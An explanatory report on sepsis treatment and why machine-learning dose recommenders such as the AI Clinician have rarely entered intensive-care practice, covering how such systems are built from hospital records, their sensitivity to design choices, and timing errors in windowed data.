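# Why machine-learning tools that recommend sepsis treatment are rarely used in intensive care

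## Sepsis treatment, the tools that advise on it, and how few are in use

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Antibiotics treat the infection, but intensive-care doctors must also keep blood flowing to the organs. Over several days, they repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give, how much of a drug to give to raise blood pressure, and when to start removing fluid. In 2018 researchers presented the AI Clinician, a system that derives such doses from hospital records, and others have since built many more. These systems often score better on past patients than the doctors who treated them, but almost no hospital uses one.

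Sepsis is common and often fatal, though estimates of its toll differ widely. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite the Global Burden of Disease Study, which used statistical models to estimate 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline, give about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* cites a mortality of 26.7% for sepsis patients in hospital and 41.9% for those in intensive care.

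### What the treatments do, and how they harm

Sepsis lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels, weakening the heart muscle and causing fluid to leak out of the circulation (*Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*). Under the current definition, a patient has septic shock, the more dangerous form, if even after enough fluid they need a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) and have a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. High lactate is a sign that the tissues are under stress.

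Doctors grade the organ failure with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, so the total runs from 0 to 24. On the original version of the scale, a patient has a score of 7 with a low dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine (3 points), a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, which suggests poor kidney function (2 points), and a platelet count of 90,000 (2 points). Because the vasopressor dose counts toward the total, the score reflects treatment as well as illness.

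Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the vessels and gives the heart more to pump. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and other tissues. In a randomised trial in Zambia, patients on an early treatment protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in the first six hours, compared with 2.0 litres for patients on standard care. In hospital, 48.1% of the protocol group died, compared with 33% of the standard care group. Prescott and colleagues point out that the volumes in that trial far exceeded what they advise, and that fluid overload is more dangerous where breathing support is scarce.

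Vasopressors raise blood pressure by acting on the blood vessels. Norepinephrine, the usual first choice, tightens the arteries and also moves blood from the veins back towards the heart, according to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*. It can cause irregular heart rhythms, and if it leaks from a small vein it can kill the surrounding tissue. In one trial, mortality was the same with a blood pressure target of 80–85 mm Hg as with 65–70, but the higher target led to more atrial fibrillation.

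Diuretics make the kidneys pass more water, and doctors use them once the patient is stable to remove fluid given earlier. Giving too much too soon lowers the blood pressure again and can injure the kidneys. Decisions about fluid, vasopressors and diuretics therefore affect one another. Limiting fluid often means starting a vasopressor earlier, and patients who receive a lot of fluid may need a diuretic later.

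### Why guidelines leave the dose open

The 2026 guideline suggests *at least* 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a person of 70 kg. No prospective trial has compared different starting volumes. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine co-funded that guideline, but its own guideline suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg.

After the first three hours, the advice becomes even less specific. For patients whose circulation is still poor, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Four randomised trials with 3,320 patients gave a pooled risk ratio for death of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10), meaning equal mortality. The panel suggests giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but CLOVERS, a large trial of early against late vasopressors,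 found no difference in deaths at 90 days. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) page lists the certainty of the evidence as low for the starting volume and very low for both the order of fluid and vasopressor and the later removal of fluid. The panel suggests removing fluid partly because patient representatives cared a great deal about avoiding swelling.

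A risk ratio of 1.00 could mean that the amount of fluid, within the range doctors normally use, matters little. It could also mean that more fluid helps some patients and hurts others, and the average hides both effects. A tool that tailors the dose to the patient can save lives only if the second explanation is at least partly right. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, with 1,467 patients in the main analysis, gives it some support. Doctors in the trial adjusted treatment to bedside signs such as how fast colour returns to a pressed fingertip. The investigators compared patients in pairs, first on death, then on time on life support, then on length of stay. Patients in the tailored group came out ahead 1.16 times as often as behind (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). According to Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance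 and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, the improvement was in the duration of organ support. The doctors in that trial tailored treatment without machine learning, so a new tool has to beat both that kind of care and fixed doses.

### How software arrives at a dose

Most treatment recommenders, meaning software that suggests what treatment or dose to give, use reinforcement learning. This is machine learning that looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. It needs a few terms:

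- The **state** is the patient's condition as the record has it at one moment: blood pressure, lactate, urine output, age and so on.
- The **action** is the treatment over the next stretch of time, often four hours. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a recommender with twelve possible treatment plans, each pairing a choice about fluid (diuretics included) with a choice about vasopressors.
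- The **reward** is a number that scores the result. A designer might give +1 when a patient leaves hospital alive and −1 when a patient dies, perhaps with small amounts on the way as the SOFA score falls or rises.
- A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

For one patient the total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the first and second actions, and γ is a number at or just below 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count slightly less. A policy's value is the average total reward over all the patients whom doctors would treat by it. If the only rewards are +1 for survival and −1 for death, given at the end, and γ is 1, a policy under which 70% of patients survive has a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one under which 75% survive has a value of 0.5.

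A program can learn a board game by playing millions of games and losing most of them, since losing harms no one, but nobody can let a program try out doses on patients that way. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) describes an alternative called offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from records of decisions that doctors have already made. The treatment pattern in those records is the clinicians' policy, and the aim is to find a better one.

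This approach has two problems. First, the state is "an imperfect record of patient condition", as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) puts it. A nurse may notice that a patient looks grey and never record it, even though the doctor acts on it. Second, each patient received only one course of treatment, so the record cannot show how the same patient would have done on another. Developers therefore have to estimate the value of a new policy from patients whom doctors treated under the old one, and every claim that a recommender outperforms doctors on past data is such an estimate.

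### Recommenders and alerts

News about "AI for sepsis" is usually about sepsis alerts, software that predicts or detects sepsis and notifies staff but doesn't choose the treatment. Hospitals do use these alerts. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 255-bed community hospital that automatically screens all its inpatients with a formula of six clinical variables. They also describe Sepsis Watch, a system in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the software's output before anyone escalates care. Alerts have sped up antibiotic treatment in several hospitals, but their effect on patients' outcomes has been modest.

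Alerts are much easier to check than recommenders. Doctors can establish afterwards, though imperfectly, whether a patient had sepsis, and compare that with what the software flagged. But if a recommended dose was never given, there is no outcome to compare. A false alert takes up a nurse's time and perhaps leads to some needless antibiotics, whereas a wrong recommendation, if a doctor follows it, means a very sick patient gets the wrong dose. Success with alerts is therefore weak evidence that recommenders are ready.

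### How few recommenders are in use

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an April 2026 paper on decision aids for intensive care, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues state that none of the systems that recommend sepsis treatment has entered practice, despite promising performance on data. They give two reasons. One is concern about bias, because critics found that early models recommended nonsensical actions and systematically under-treated patients with more severe sepsis. The other is that the tools fit badly with how experts decide. An experienced doctor often recognises the situation, settles on a plan and then tests it, so a recommendation that arrives at that point is a second opinion that takes time to check.

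That claim comes from the background of a research paper, and nobody has surveyed hospitals to confirm it. Some units may use in-house tools they have never written about. The explanation also comes from researchers who argue for software that supports doctors' reasoning in ways other than recommending a dose. But other papers from the same year give a similar picture. In May, Nguyen and colleagues judged that most data on machine-learning fluid strategies were retrospective and mainly useful for generating hypotheses. In September, Zhao found that most reported progress in healthcare reinforcement learning was far from routine use. In October, the paper on the twelve-plan recommender, from largely the same group as the April paper, still referred to "steep barriers to implementation in practice".

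The best numbers on the gap come from Frost and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026.

| How the researchers evaluated their system | Studies |
|---|---|
| Prospective trial in people | 3 |
| Simulated environment | 2 |
| Past records only | 45 |

So nine in ten used only past records. The review covers all of medicine, and at least one of the three human trials concerned insulin for diabetes, so the share that reached human trials could be lower than 6% for sepsis treatment. Frost and colleagues find the shortage of trials unsurprising because they are so hard to run. In the developers' defence, Zhao adds that a good score on old data is an early result and should not count as a failed trial. Such a score can show which ideas deserve a trial and which have too little data behind them, but it is misleading to present it as a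 clinical improvement.

Guideline writers know of this research but have not adopted it. Prescott and colleagues cite a study in which a reinforcement-learning model would have started vasopressin, a second vasopressor, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 μg/kg/min, whereas the clinicians started it at 0.37. The guideline mentions the model only for comparison with the panel members' own usual threshold of 0.3. *Septischer Schock*, published in Deutsches Ärzteblatt in November 2026, reported that earlier vasopressin had not reduced deaths in septic shock. This is a reason for caution about starting earlier, though it does not settle whether tailoring the timing to each patient would help.

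### What a hospital would have to find out

Zhao arranges the evidence for such a tool as a ladder with six rungs. It starts with whether the decision problem makes clinical sense and climbs through the data, the estimate of benefit and stress tests to a prospective study and monitoring after launch. Each rung depends on the ones below it. An impressive survival estimate is worth little if the software had the order of events wrong. For sepsis treatment, a hospital that wants to judge a recommender can put the questions in this order:

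1. How does the tool turn a patient's record into states, actions and rewards, and would an intensive-care doctor accept that translation?
2. Did the processing keep events in order, so that a dose does not appear to come before the reading that prompted it?
3. Sicker patients get more treatment. Could the software have mistaken that for harm from the treatment, and do the patients in the data resemble the hospital's own?
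4. How large is the estimated survival benefit, how many patients does it really rest on, and does it hold up under a different method of estimation?
5. Where do the recommendations depart from what doctors do, and are those departures plausible?
6. Do doctors make better decisions with the advice in front of them than without it?
7. Does the tool work on live data, with missing and late entries, and what safety checks and approval does it need?
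8. Do patients fare better than similar patients whose doctors did not have the tool?

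## How a treatment recommender is built from hospital records

The AI Clinician is the best-known sepsis treatment recommender, and most later ones borrow at least part of its design. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on records from 128 others (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

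### Turning a record into a table

The developers began with MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 admissions to the hospital's intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012. They kept adults who met the current definition of sepsis, identified in the records by a doctor's orders for both antibiotics and a culture to look for infection, together with a SOFA score of 2 or higher. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions no longer meant to prolong life would have distorted the result. This left 17,083 admissions, with 18.9% of the patients dying within 90 days.

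For each admission, the developers extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, urine output, and the fluids and vasopressors given. The data ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this period into four-hour windows, averaging some readings within each window (such as heart rate) and adding up others (such as urine output). Where a reading was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps using data from similar patients. This produced a table for each patient with at most 18 rows, one for each window.

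A four-hour window is long for intensive care, where doctors may change a vasopressor dose several times in one shift. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded that the window was coarse and called it a trade-off between having enough data and catching sudden changes. Windows can also scramble the order of events.

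### States, actions and the reward

Forty-eight readings can combine in a vast number of ways, but the method works only if similar situations recur many times in the data. The developers therefore used k-means clustering to group the windows into 750 clusters, each of which is a state. The algorithm places 750 centres among the data, assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Every four hours a patient either stays in the same state or moves to another, until the record ends in survival or death.

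A patient on the first day and another on the third can be in the same state, and the model then recommends the same treatment for both. It uses no information about how each patient reached that state, except what the 48 variables capture.

Each action combines a fluid level and a vasopressor level. Level 1 means none, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Vasopressor doses are converted to norepinephrine equivalents to put different drugs on one scale.

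| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (μg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The recommender chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The top fluid level is so wide that it includes both 600 mL and 2.1 litres, the guideline's starting volume for a 70 kg patient. Doctors argue most about how much fluid to give in the first hours, and the recommender can offer little guidance on this beyond suggesting a large amount.

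The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. In the Boston data, the developers could use survival at 90 days. Critics had suggested rewarding blood pressure instead, but in their 2019 reply the developers cited trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but patients did no better, or did worse, in the long run. They added that senior doctors often warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good".

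### Finding the best action in each state

Once the states and actions are defined, the program counts how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action. It divides each count by the number of times doctors took that action in that state. If doctors gave a certain dose 200 times in state 412, and the patient was in state 87 four hours later on 30 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that move is 0.15.

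These probabilities go into an equation for the value of a state *s* under a policy π:

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Σₛ′ T(s′,s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, T(s′,s,a) is the probability of moving to state *s′* after that action, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. The discount factor γ was 0.99. The value of a state is the average, over possible actions and next states, of the next state's reward plus its discounted value.

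Take an invented state with low blood pressure and raised lactate, from which patients go either to a better state worth 80 or to a worse one worth 10. Doctors gave more fluid and no vasopressor 200 times, and 120 of those patients improved. They gave little fluid and a low dose of vasopressor 50 times, and 35 improved. Neither next state ends the record, so there is no reward yet:

- More fluid: 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10) = 51.5
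- Low-dose vasopressor: 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10) = 58.4

In this state, clinicians choose fluid 80% of the time and a vasopressor 20% of the time, so the value of their policy is 0.8 × 51.5 + 0.2 × 58.4 = 52.9. A policy that always chooses the vasopressor is worth 58.4. But this advantage depends on very few patients. If five of the 50 vasopressor patients had got worse instead of better, the two actions would have the same value.

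The values 80 and 10 depend on what happens in later states, so the developers used policy iteration. The program starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, and switches each state to the action with the highest value. It repeats these steps until no switch improves the policy. If a better choice in a later state raises the value of the worse state from 10 to 40, the two actions are worth 63.4 and 67.3. The vasopressor's value is still higher, but by about 4 points instead of 7.

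The program excluded actions recorded fewer than five times in a given state, to stay within what doctors commonly did. That limit matters because the data are thin. The training set had 13,666 admissions with about 14 windows each, or roughly 260 windows per state. That averages about ten for each of the 25 actions, and doctors do not choose all actions equally often. In the 2019 reply, the developers reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it.

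The developers also used their table of probabilities to simulate 2.5 million patients treated the way doctors had treated the real ones. Simulated mortality came within a tenth of a percentage point of the actual figure. This is a sound check on the counting, but it can't confirm the probabilities for unusual doses, because the simulated patients received the doctors' usual ones.

### What the developers claimed

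The developers built 500 such models from different random selections of the data. They scored each model's policy with weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value from past patients by giving more weight to those whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. They kept the model whose score had the highest lower bound on its 95% confidence interval and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a database run by Philips. They had excluded 331 of that database's 459 units because those units' records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse.

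On a scale from −100 to 100, the clinicians' policy had a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough way to convert such values into mortality. The value is about γᵀ × (100 − 200m), where γ is the discount factor, T the number of time windows and m the mortality. With 14 windows, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and 84.5 corresponds to 1 or 2%. That would be a very large improvement, given that trials comparing liberal with restrictive fluid treatment found equal mortality, and the estimate needs separate checks before it can be believed.

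The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test data were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and following the tool's recommendations would have raised that to 30%.

The developers' other main result didn't depend on the value estimate. They compared each dose given with the recommended one and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched and rose as the gap widened in either direction. The vasopressor dose was very close to the recommendation 58% of the time. But patients received no vasopressor 83% of the time, so periods without the drug must account for at least 41 of those 58 percentage points. Patients who need no vasopressor are less sick, so part of the low mortality among the matches probably reflects milder illness rather than the advice.

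The 2019 reply described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. The 2018 paper had also called for prospective trials.

### What changes when the builder chooses differently

The 750 states, the four-hour intervals and the reward of ±100 are all researchers' choices, and the first choice is which patients to include. Studies using records from the same Boston hospital have included very different groups, depending on the years they covered and the rules they applied. One study of treatment models had 7,956 patients, while Huang (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, assembled 35,239 from the newer MIMIC-IV database. Huang criticized earlier work for often relying on outdated data and on preparation steps that others could not reproduce, and published a fixed set of steps that also covers antibiotics and mechanical ventilation.

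The policy is sensitive to how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues, a team that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, clustered sepsis patients into 100 states and derived a policy. They then repeated the clustering four times, changing only the random starting point. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 states instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%.

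Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) seem to contradict this in *ICU-Sepsis*. They rebuilt the AI Clinician's patient model as a public test bed for algorithms, with 716 states and a stricter rule that an action must appear more than 20 times in a state. They found no significant differences between the environments produced with 30 random seeds.

Both findings can hold, because Choudhary and colleagues studied the properties of the whole environment, while Gottesman and colleagues studied individual recommendations. If several actions have almost the same value, a small shift in the clusters changes which one ranks highest but barely changes the overall estimate. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV and found that it often gave several actions similar values. In the environment that Choudhary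 and colleagues built, choosing at random gives 78% survival and the best possible policy gives 88%, so choosing every treatment as well as possible adds ten percentage points. A doctor who sees only the recommended dose can't tell how much better it scored than the alternatives.

The set of actions a program can choose from also affects its advice. Gottesman and colleagues let one program decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had identified patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared. Narrow tools such as OVISS, which recommends when to start vasopressin, could have the same problem, though a narrower question also means that each recommendation is based on more patients.

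Many researchers have replaced the table of states with a neural network that estimates the value of each action directly from the patient's readings, without grouping patients' conditions into clusters. This approach is called deep reinforcement learning. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used it in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), before the AI Clinician was published. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) reports a policy with an estimated survival rate up to 10.03% higher than the doctors' and very different vasopressor use.

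*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), by Lu, Shahn and colleagues, was the most thorough early test of how much a model's recommendations depend on its builder's choices. They trained a standard deep model on data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, divided into one-hour windows, and rewarded it whenever a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days fell. Then they changed one setting at a time and counted the treatments the model recommended for patients outside its training data.

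| Set-up | Windows with any vasopressor | Windows with any fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour windows | 16% | 40% |
| Starting model | 60% | 32% |
| Starting model, five random seeds | 52–73% | 25–39% |
| Different network for summarising the patient's history | 77% | 39% |
| Past doses left out of the state | 100% | over 99% |
| Doctors, four-hour windows | 26% | 49% |
| Model, four-hour windows | 71% | 68% |

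Part of the rise with four-hour windows occurs because a longer window is more likely to contain a dose, which raises the doctors' figures too. The recommended doses also became larger and varied more between random seeds when Lu and colleagues rewarded long-term survival instead of the change in predicted risk. Under one version of the reward, the model recommended the highest fluid level 40% of the time.

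The effect of the seed is the most troubling, because a seed only sets the random numbers from which the network starts, and doctors have no medical basis for preferring one. Policies trained with different seeds varied widely in how often they recommended vasopressors, but their estimated values were close together, so the value estimate can't be used to choose between them.

Lu and colleagues did have a clear answer on whether the patient's state should include past doses. A model that ignores them recommends a vasopressor in every window, which would plainly harm patients. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way harm from treatment builds up. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid gain less from more of it, tend to do worse, and are less likely to be given it. If the state leaves out past doses, the model links these patients' poor outcomes to withholding treatment and overestimates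 the benefit of more. All three earlier deep models for sepsis that Lu and colleagues examined had left past doses out.

Lu and colleagues studied one algorithm and compared its recommendations rather than patient outcomes, so their study cannot show which version would be safest. Unlike the AI Clinician's developers, they did not restrict the model to common actions. They suspected that much of the instability came from recommendations far outside normal practice. Newer models often include a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

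### Other ways to define success

The reward defines what the builder considers good treatment. A reward for survival alone matches what patients care about, but it comes only once, after perhaps 18 decisions, and doesn't show which of them helped. Many designers therefore add smaller rewards for a falling SOFA score, but these can penalize treatment. Starting a low dose of norepinephrine in a patient with low blood pressure raises the circulation part of the score from 1 to 3, so the program loses reward for giving the drug, whether or not the patient improves.

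Other recommenders reward the readings that doctors aim for. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026), whose method chooses exact doses instead of dose levels, sets two goals, a mean blood pressure of at least 65 mm Hg and a lactate of at most 2 mmol/L. It also penalises treatment, with a hundredth of the weight given to those goals. The objective doesn't include survival. Doctors would recognise these goals, but they are the kind of short-term target that the AI Clinician's developers had argued against.

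Tan, Chan and colleagues, in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), tried to derive the reward from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. They had a large language model read these summaries for patients in MIMIC-IV and score each stay from 1 (death after rapid, possibly preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). The model also rated how relevant each summary was to sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

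A second network then assigns a reward to every state and action. The researchers trained it on pairs of patients, so that the one with the higher score would have the higher total. If two patients have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's probability that the first had the better course is

exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

so totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. Pairs with a larger difference in score, and summaries more relevant to sepsis, count for more in training. The attraction is that the reward can distinguish a survivor who went home well from one who left with failing kidneys, and it does so in every window instead of once at the end.

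Tan and colleagues trained otherwise identical deep models on this reward and on three common ones, using 25,370 intensive-care stays. They measured how far doctors' treatment was from each model's advice, and whether patients did worse as the distance grew. The new reward was no better than the common ones for deaths, but it did better for recovery. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, one standard deviation more disagreement with its model went with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the strongest link of any model they tested. The ranking held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, with smaller effects.

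This is the same type of evidence as the AI Clinician's matching doses, and Tan and colleagues say that it shows association, not cause. Another weakness is that the reward depends on the treatment as well as the patient. Sicker patients get more treatment and end up with worse summaries, so unless the state captures the whole difference in sickness, the network can learn to count heavy treatment as a bad sign in itself. The state has 48 variables, including urine output and time since onset, but it leaves out past doses of fluid and vasopressor, the omission that did the most damage in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

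### Recommending from similar patients

Sivaraman's group retrained the AI Clinician in 2023, but the model it built for its April 2026 study of decision aids does not use reinforcement learning to choose a treatment. The group tested this model further in October.

One recommender uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. During training, the network had to restore values that the developers had shifted or hidden, which required it to learn which readings go together. Its internal numbers serve as coordinates that place similar patients close to each other. For a new patient, the program finds the 100 closest four-hour windows from past patients with a similar SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. It groups these windows by which of twelve treatment plans the patient received next and calculates the share of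 patients in each group who died in hospital. It then recommends the plan with the lowest share.

The twelve plans combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with three about vasopressors (none, one, or several). These options are coarser than the AI Clinician's grid, but closer to how a doctor would describe the decision. They also include removing fluid with a diuretic, which the AI Clinician could not recommend. The reasoning is easy to explain, because Sivaraman and colleagues could tell doctors that the advice came from what had happened to 100 similar patients.

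If a hundred similar patients were spread evenly over the twelve plans, each plan would have about eight, and one death among eight patients changes the estimated mortality by 12.5 percentage points. In practice, most of the similar patients received the common plans, so the rare plans have even fewer. The estimate also covers only one decision at a time. It describes patients who received a certain plan for four hours and then whatever their doctors chose, so it cannot account for how a plan might make a better one possible later, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning. The model predicts death moderately well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 74% of the time.

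Researchers have begun using language models to choose doses as well. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a language model simulates how a patient would respond to several doses before it prescribes one. In one example, it predicted that the patient would be stable or improve with very high fluid, medium fluid, or medium fluid plus a little vasopressor, and it chose to continue the very high fluid. The model prescribes a fluid level and a vasopressor level for the next four hours, much as the AI Clinician did in 2018.

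## Checking the timing of the records

Developers turn a patient's record into a table with one row for each four-hour window, without recording when in the window each event happened. A recommender has to learn from what the doctor knew before choosing a dose. If developers take both the patient's state and the treatment from the same row, some of the readings in the state were taken after the treatment and partly resulted from it.

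### A treatment paired with its own effect

Take an invented patient whose blood pressure falls at 08:10. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 08:30, and the pressure is normal by noon.

| Time | Mean blood pressure (mm Hg) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | 52 | none |
| 08:30 | 54 | norepinephrine starts |
| 09:00 | 66 | continues |
| 10:00 | 72 | continues |
| 11:00 | 74 | continues |
| 11:45 | 75 | continues |

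The six readings average 65.5, just above the usual target of 65, so the row for 08:00 to 12:00 shows a patient with adequate blood pressure who received norepinephrine. If the developer had kept the last reading instead of the average, the pressure in the row would be 75. A program trained on many such rows learns that doctors give norepinephrine to patients with normal pressure.

This can also make a useful drug look useless. Suppose that blood pressure falls early in the window in 100 of 300 patients, and that doctors start norepinephrine in 80 of those 100, who are no sicker than the other 20. By the end of the window, the pressure has recovered in 60 of the 80 treated patients and 10 of the 20 untreated ones. Later, 10% of the patients whose pressure recovered die, as do 40% of those whose pressure did not recover and 5% of the 200 whose pressure never fell.

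| Patients compared | Deaths with norepinephrine | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure when the doctor decided | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Low pressure in the window's summary | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Normal pressure in the window's summary | 6 of 60 (10%) | 11 of 210 (5%) |

The first row gives the right comparison and shows that the drug saves lives. A program that takes its states from the summaries uses only the other two rows. Among patients with low blood pressure, the drug seems to do nothing, because the patients it helped have moved to the normal group. In the normal group, it seems to double the death rate, because most of the untreated patients there were never in danger. This distortion arises even though the treated and untreated patients were equally sick when the doctors decided, so it is separate from confounding by indication.

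According to their university's news release, Tang, Yao, Parbhoo and Wiens reported in 2026 that about 80% of the papers they examined, including their own, contained the error. It led to wrong recommendations in nearly half of the states. In a simulation, the trained policies lowered mortality by 8 to 10%, but only after the researchers had fixed the error.

Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation because they can treat the same simulated patients under both policies. Developers working with real records could easily miss the error, because they usually score a policy on patients whose records were processed in the same way. So many papers had the error that a hospital reading an older study of a recommender should assume its timing is wrong unless the developers can show otherwise.

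### The one-step shift

To correct the table, a programmer pairs the summary of each window's readings with the treatment in the next window instead of the same one. They do this by moving the treatment column up by one row and dropping each patient's last row, which has no later treatment.

The shifted table also matches what a tool could do at the bedside. At noon, the tool would have the readings from 08:00 to 12:00 and could advise on the dose for the next four hours. A tool trained on unshifted rows would use the same readings to recommend a dose for the four hours that had just passed.

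The shift works well when the doctor reacts slowly. If a raised lactate comes back at 07:30 and the doctor gives fluid at 08:30, the shift correctly pairs the fluid with the window containing the result. It works badly for the patient with the falling blood pressure. The norepinephrine started at 08:30 is now paired with the summary for 04:00 to 08:00, when the pressure was, say, 74. The fall at 08:10 appears in the following state, which averages 65.5. A program would again learn that doctors give norepinephrine to patients with normal pressure, and the pressure would now seem to drop after the drug.

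The shift keeps future information out of the state, but it also leaves the state up to four hours out of date. The reading that prompted a treatment then looks like a result of that treatment.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. All the patients were on a continuous insulin infusion, where staff adjust the rate according to the patient's blood glucose. The researchers looked for pairs in which a reading outside the normal range led to a change of rate. They found 39,342 cases of high glucose followed by more insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 cases of low glucose followed by less insulin or none, with a median delay of 8 minutes. With the shift in place, the windows reversed the order of cause and effect in over 70% of pairs. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with window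 length.

If a reading comes at a random point in a window W minutes long, and the response follows g minutes later, the chance that both fall in the same window is 1 − g/W when g is smaller than W.

| Delay between reading and response | 1-hour windows | 2-hour windows | 4-hour windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| 14 minutes | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 0% | 0% | 50% |

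Shortening the windows from four hours to one solves the problem for slow decisions but does little for those that staff make within minutes. Frost and colleagues did not measure vasopressors, but staff adjust norepinephrine to blood pressure much as they adjust insulin to glucose, so the share of reversed pairs could well be similar. Fluid decisions that wait for a laboratory result should be less affected.

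Grouping the insulin records into time windows distorts them in two other ways. Averaging hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, because a high and a low reading can average out to a normal value. When staff changed the insulin rate several times within a window, the changes became a single action. The same would happen if a doctor started norepinephrine at 0.05 μg/kg/min, doubled it an hour later and halved it again within the same window.

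### What the distortion does to a trained program

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already shown that wide windows can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment, a problem they called discretization bias. They simulated a spring that an action pushes in one direction, and made the action more likely when recent measurements were low, much as doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low. They recorded only about one measurement in five, merged 10, 20 or 25 time steps into each window, and used a program to estimate the effect of the action.

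With windows of 20 and 25 steps, the program got the direction of the action's push on the spring wrong. When the simulated actions did not depend on earlier measurements, every window length gave the right answer. A model that kept the exact times was right in both cases. Schulam and Saria explain the bias as a form of confounding. The values and times that influenced the action are missing from the averaged data, so the program can't adjust for them. Their test was easy because the program was given everything about the spring except the effect of the action.

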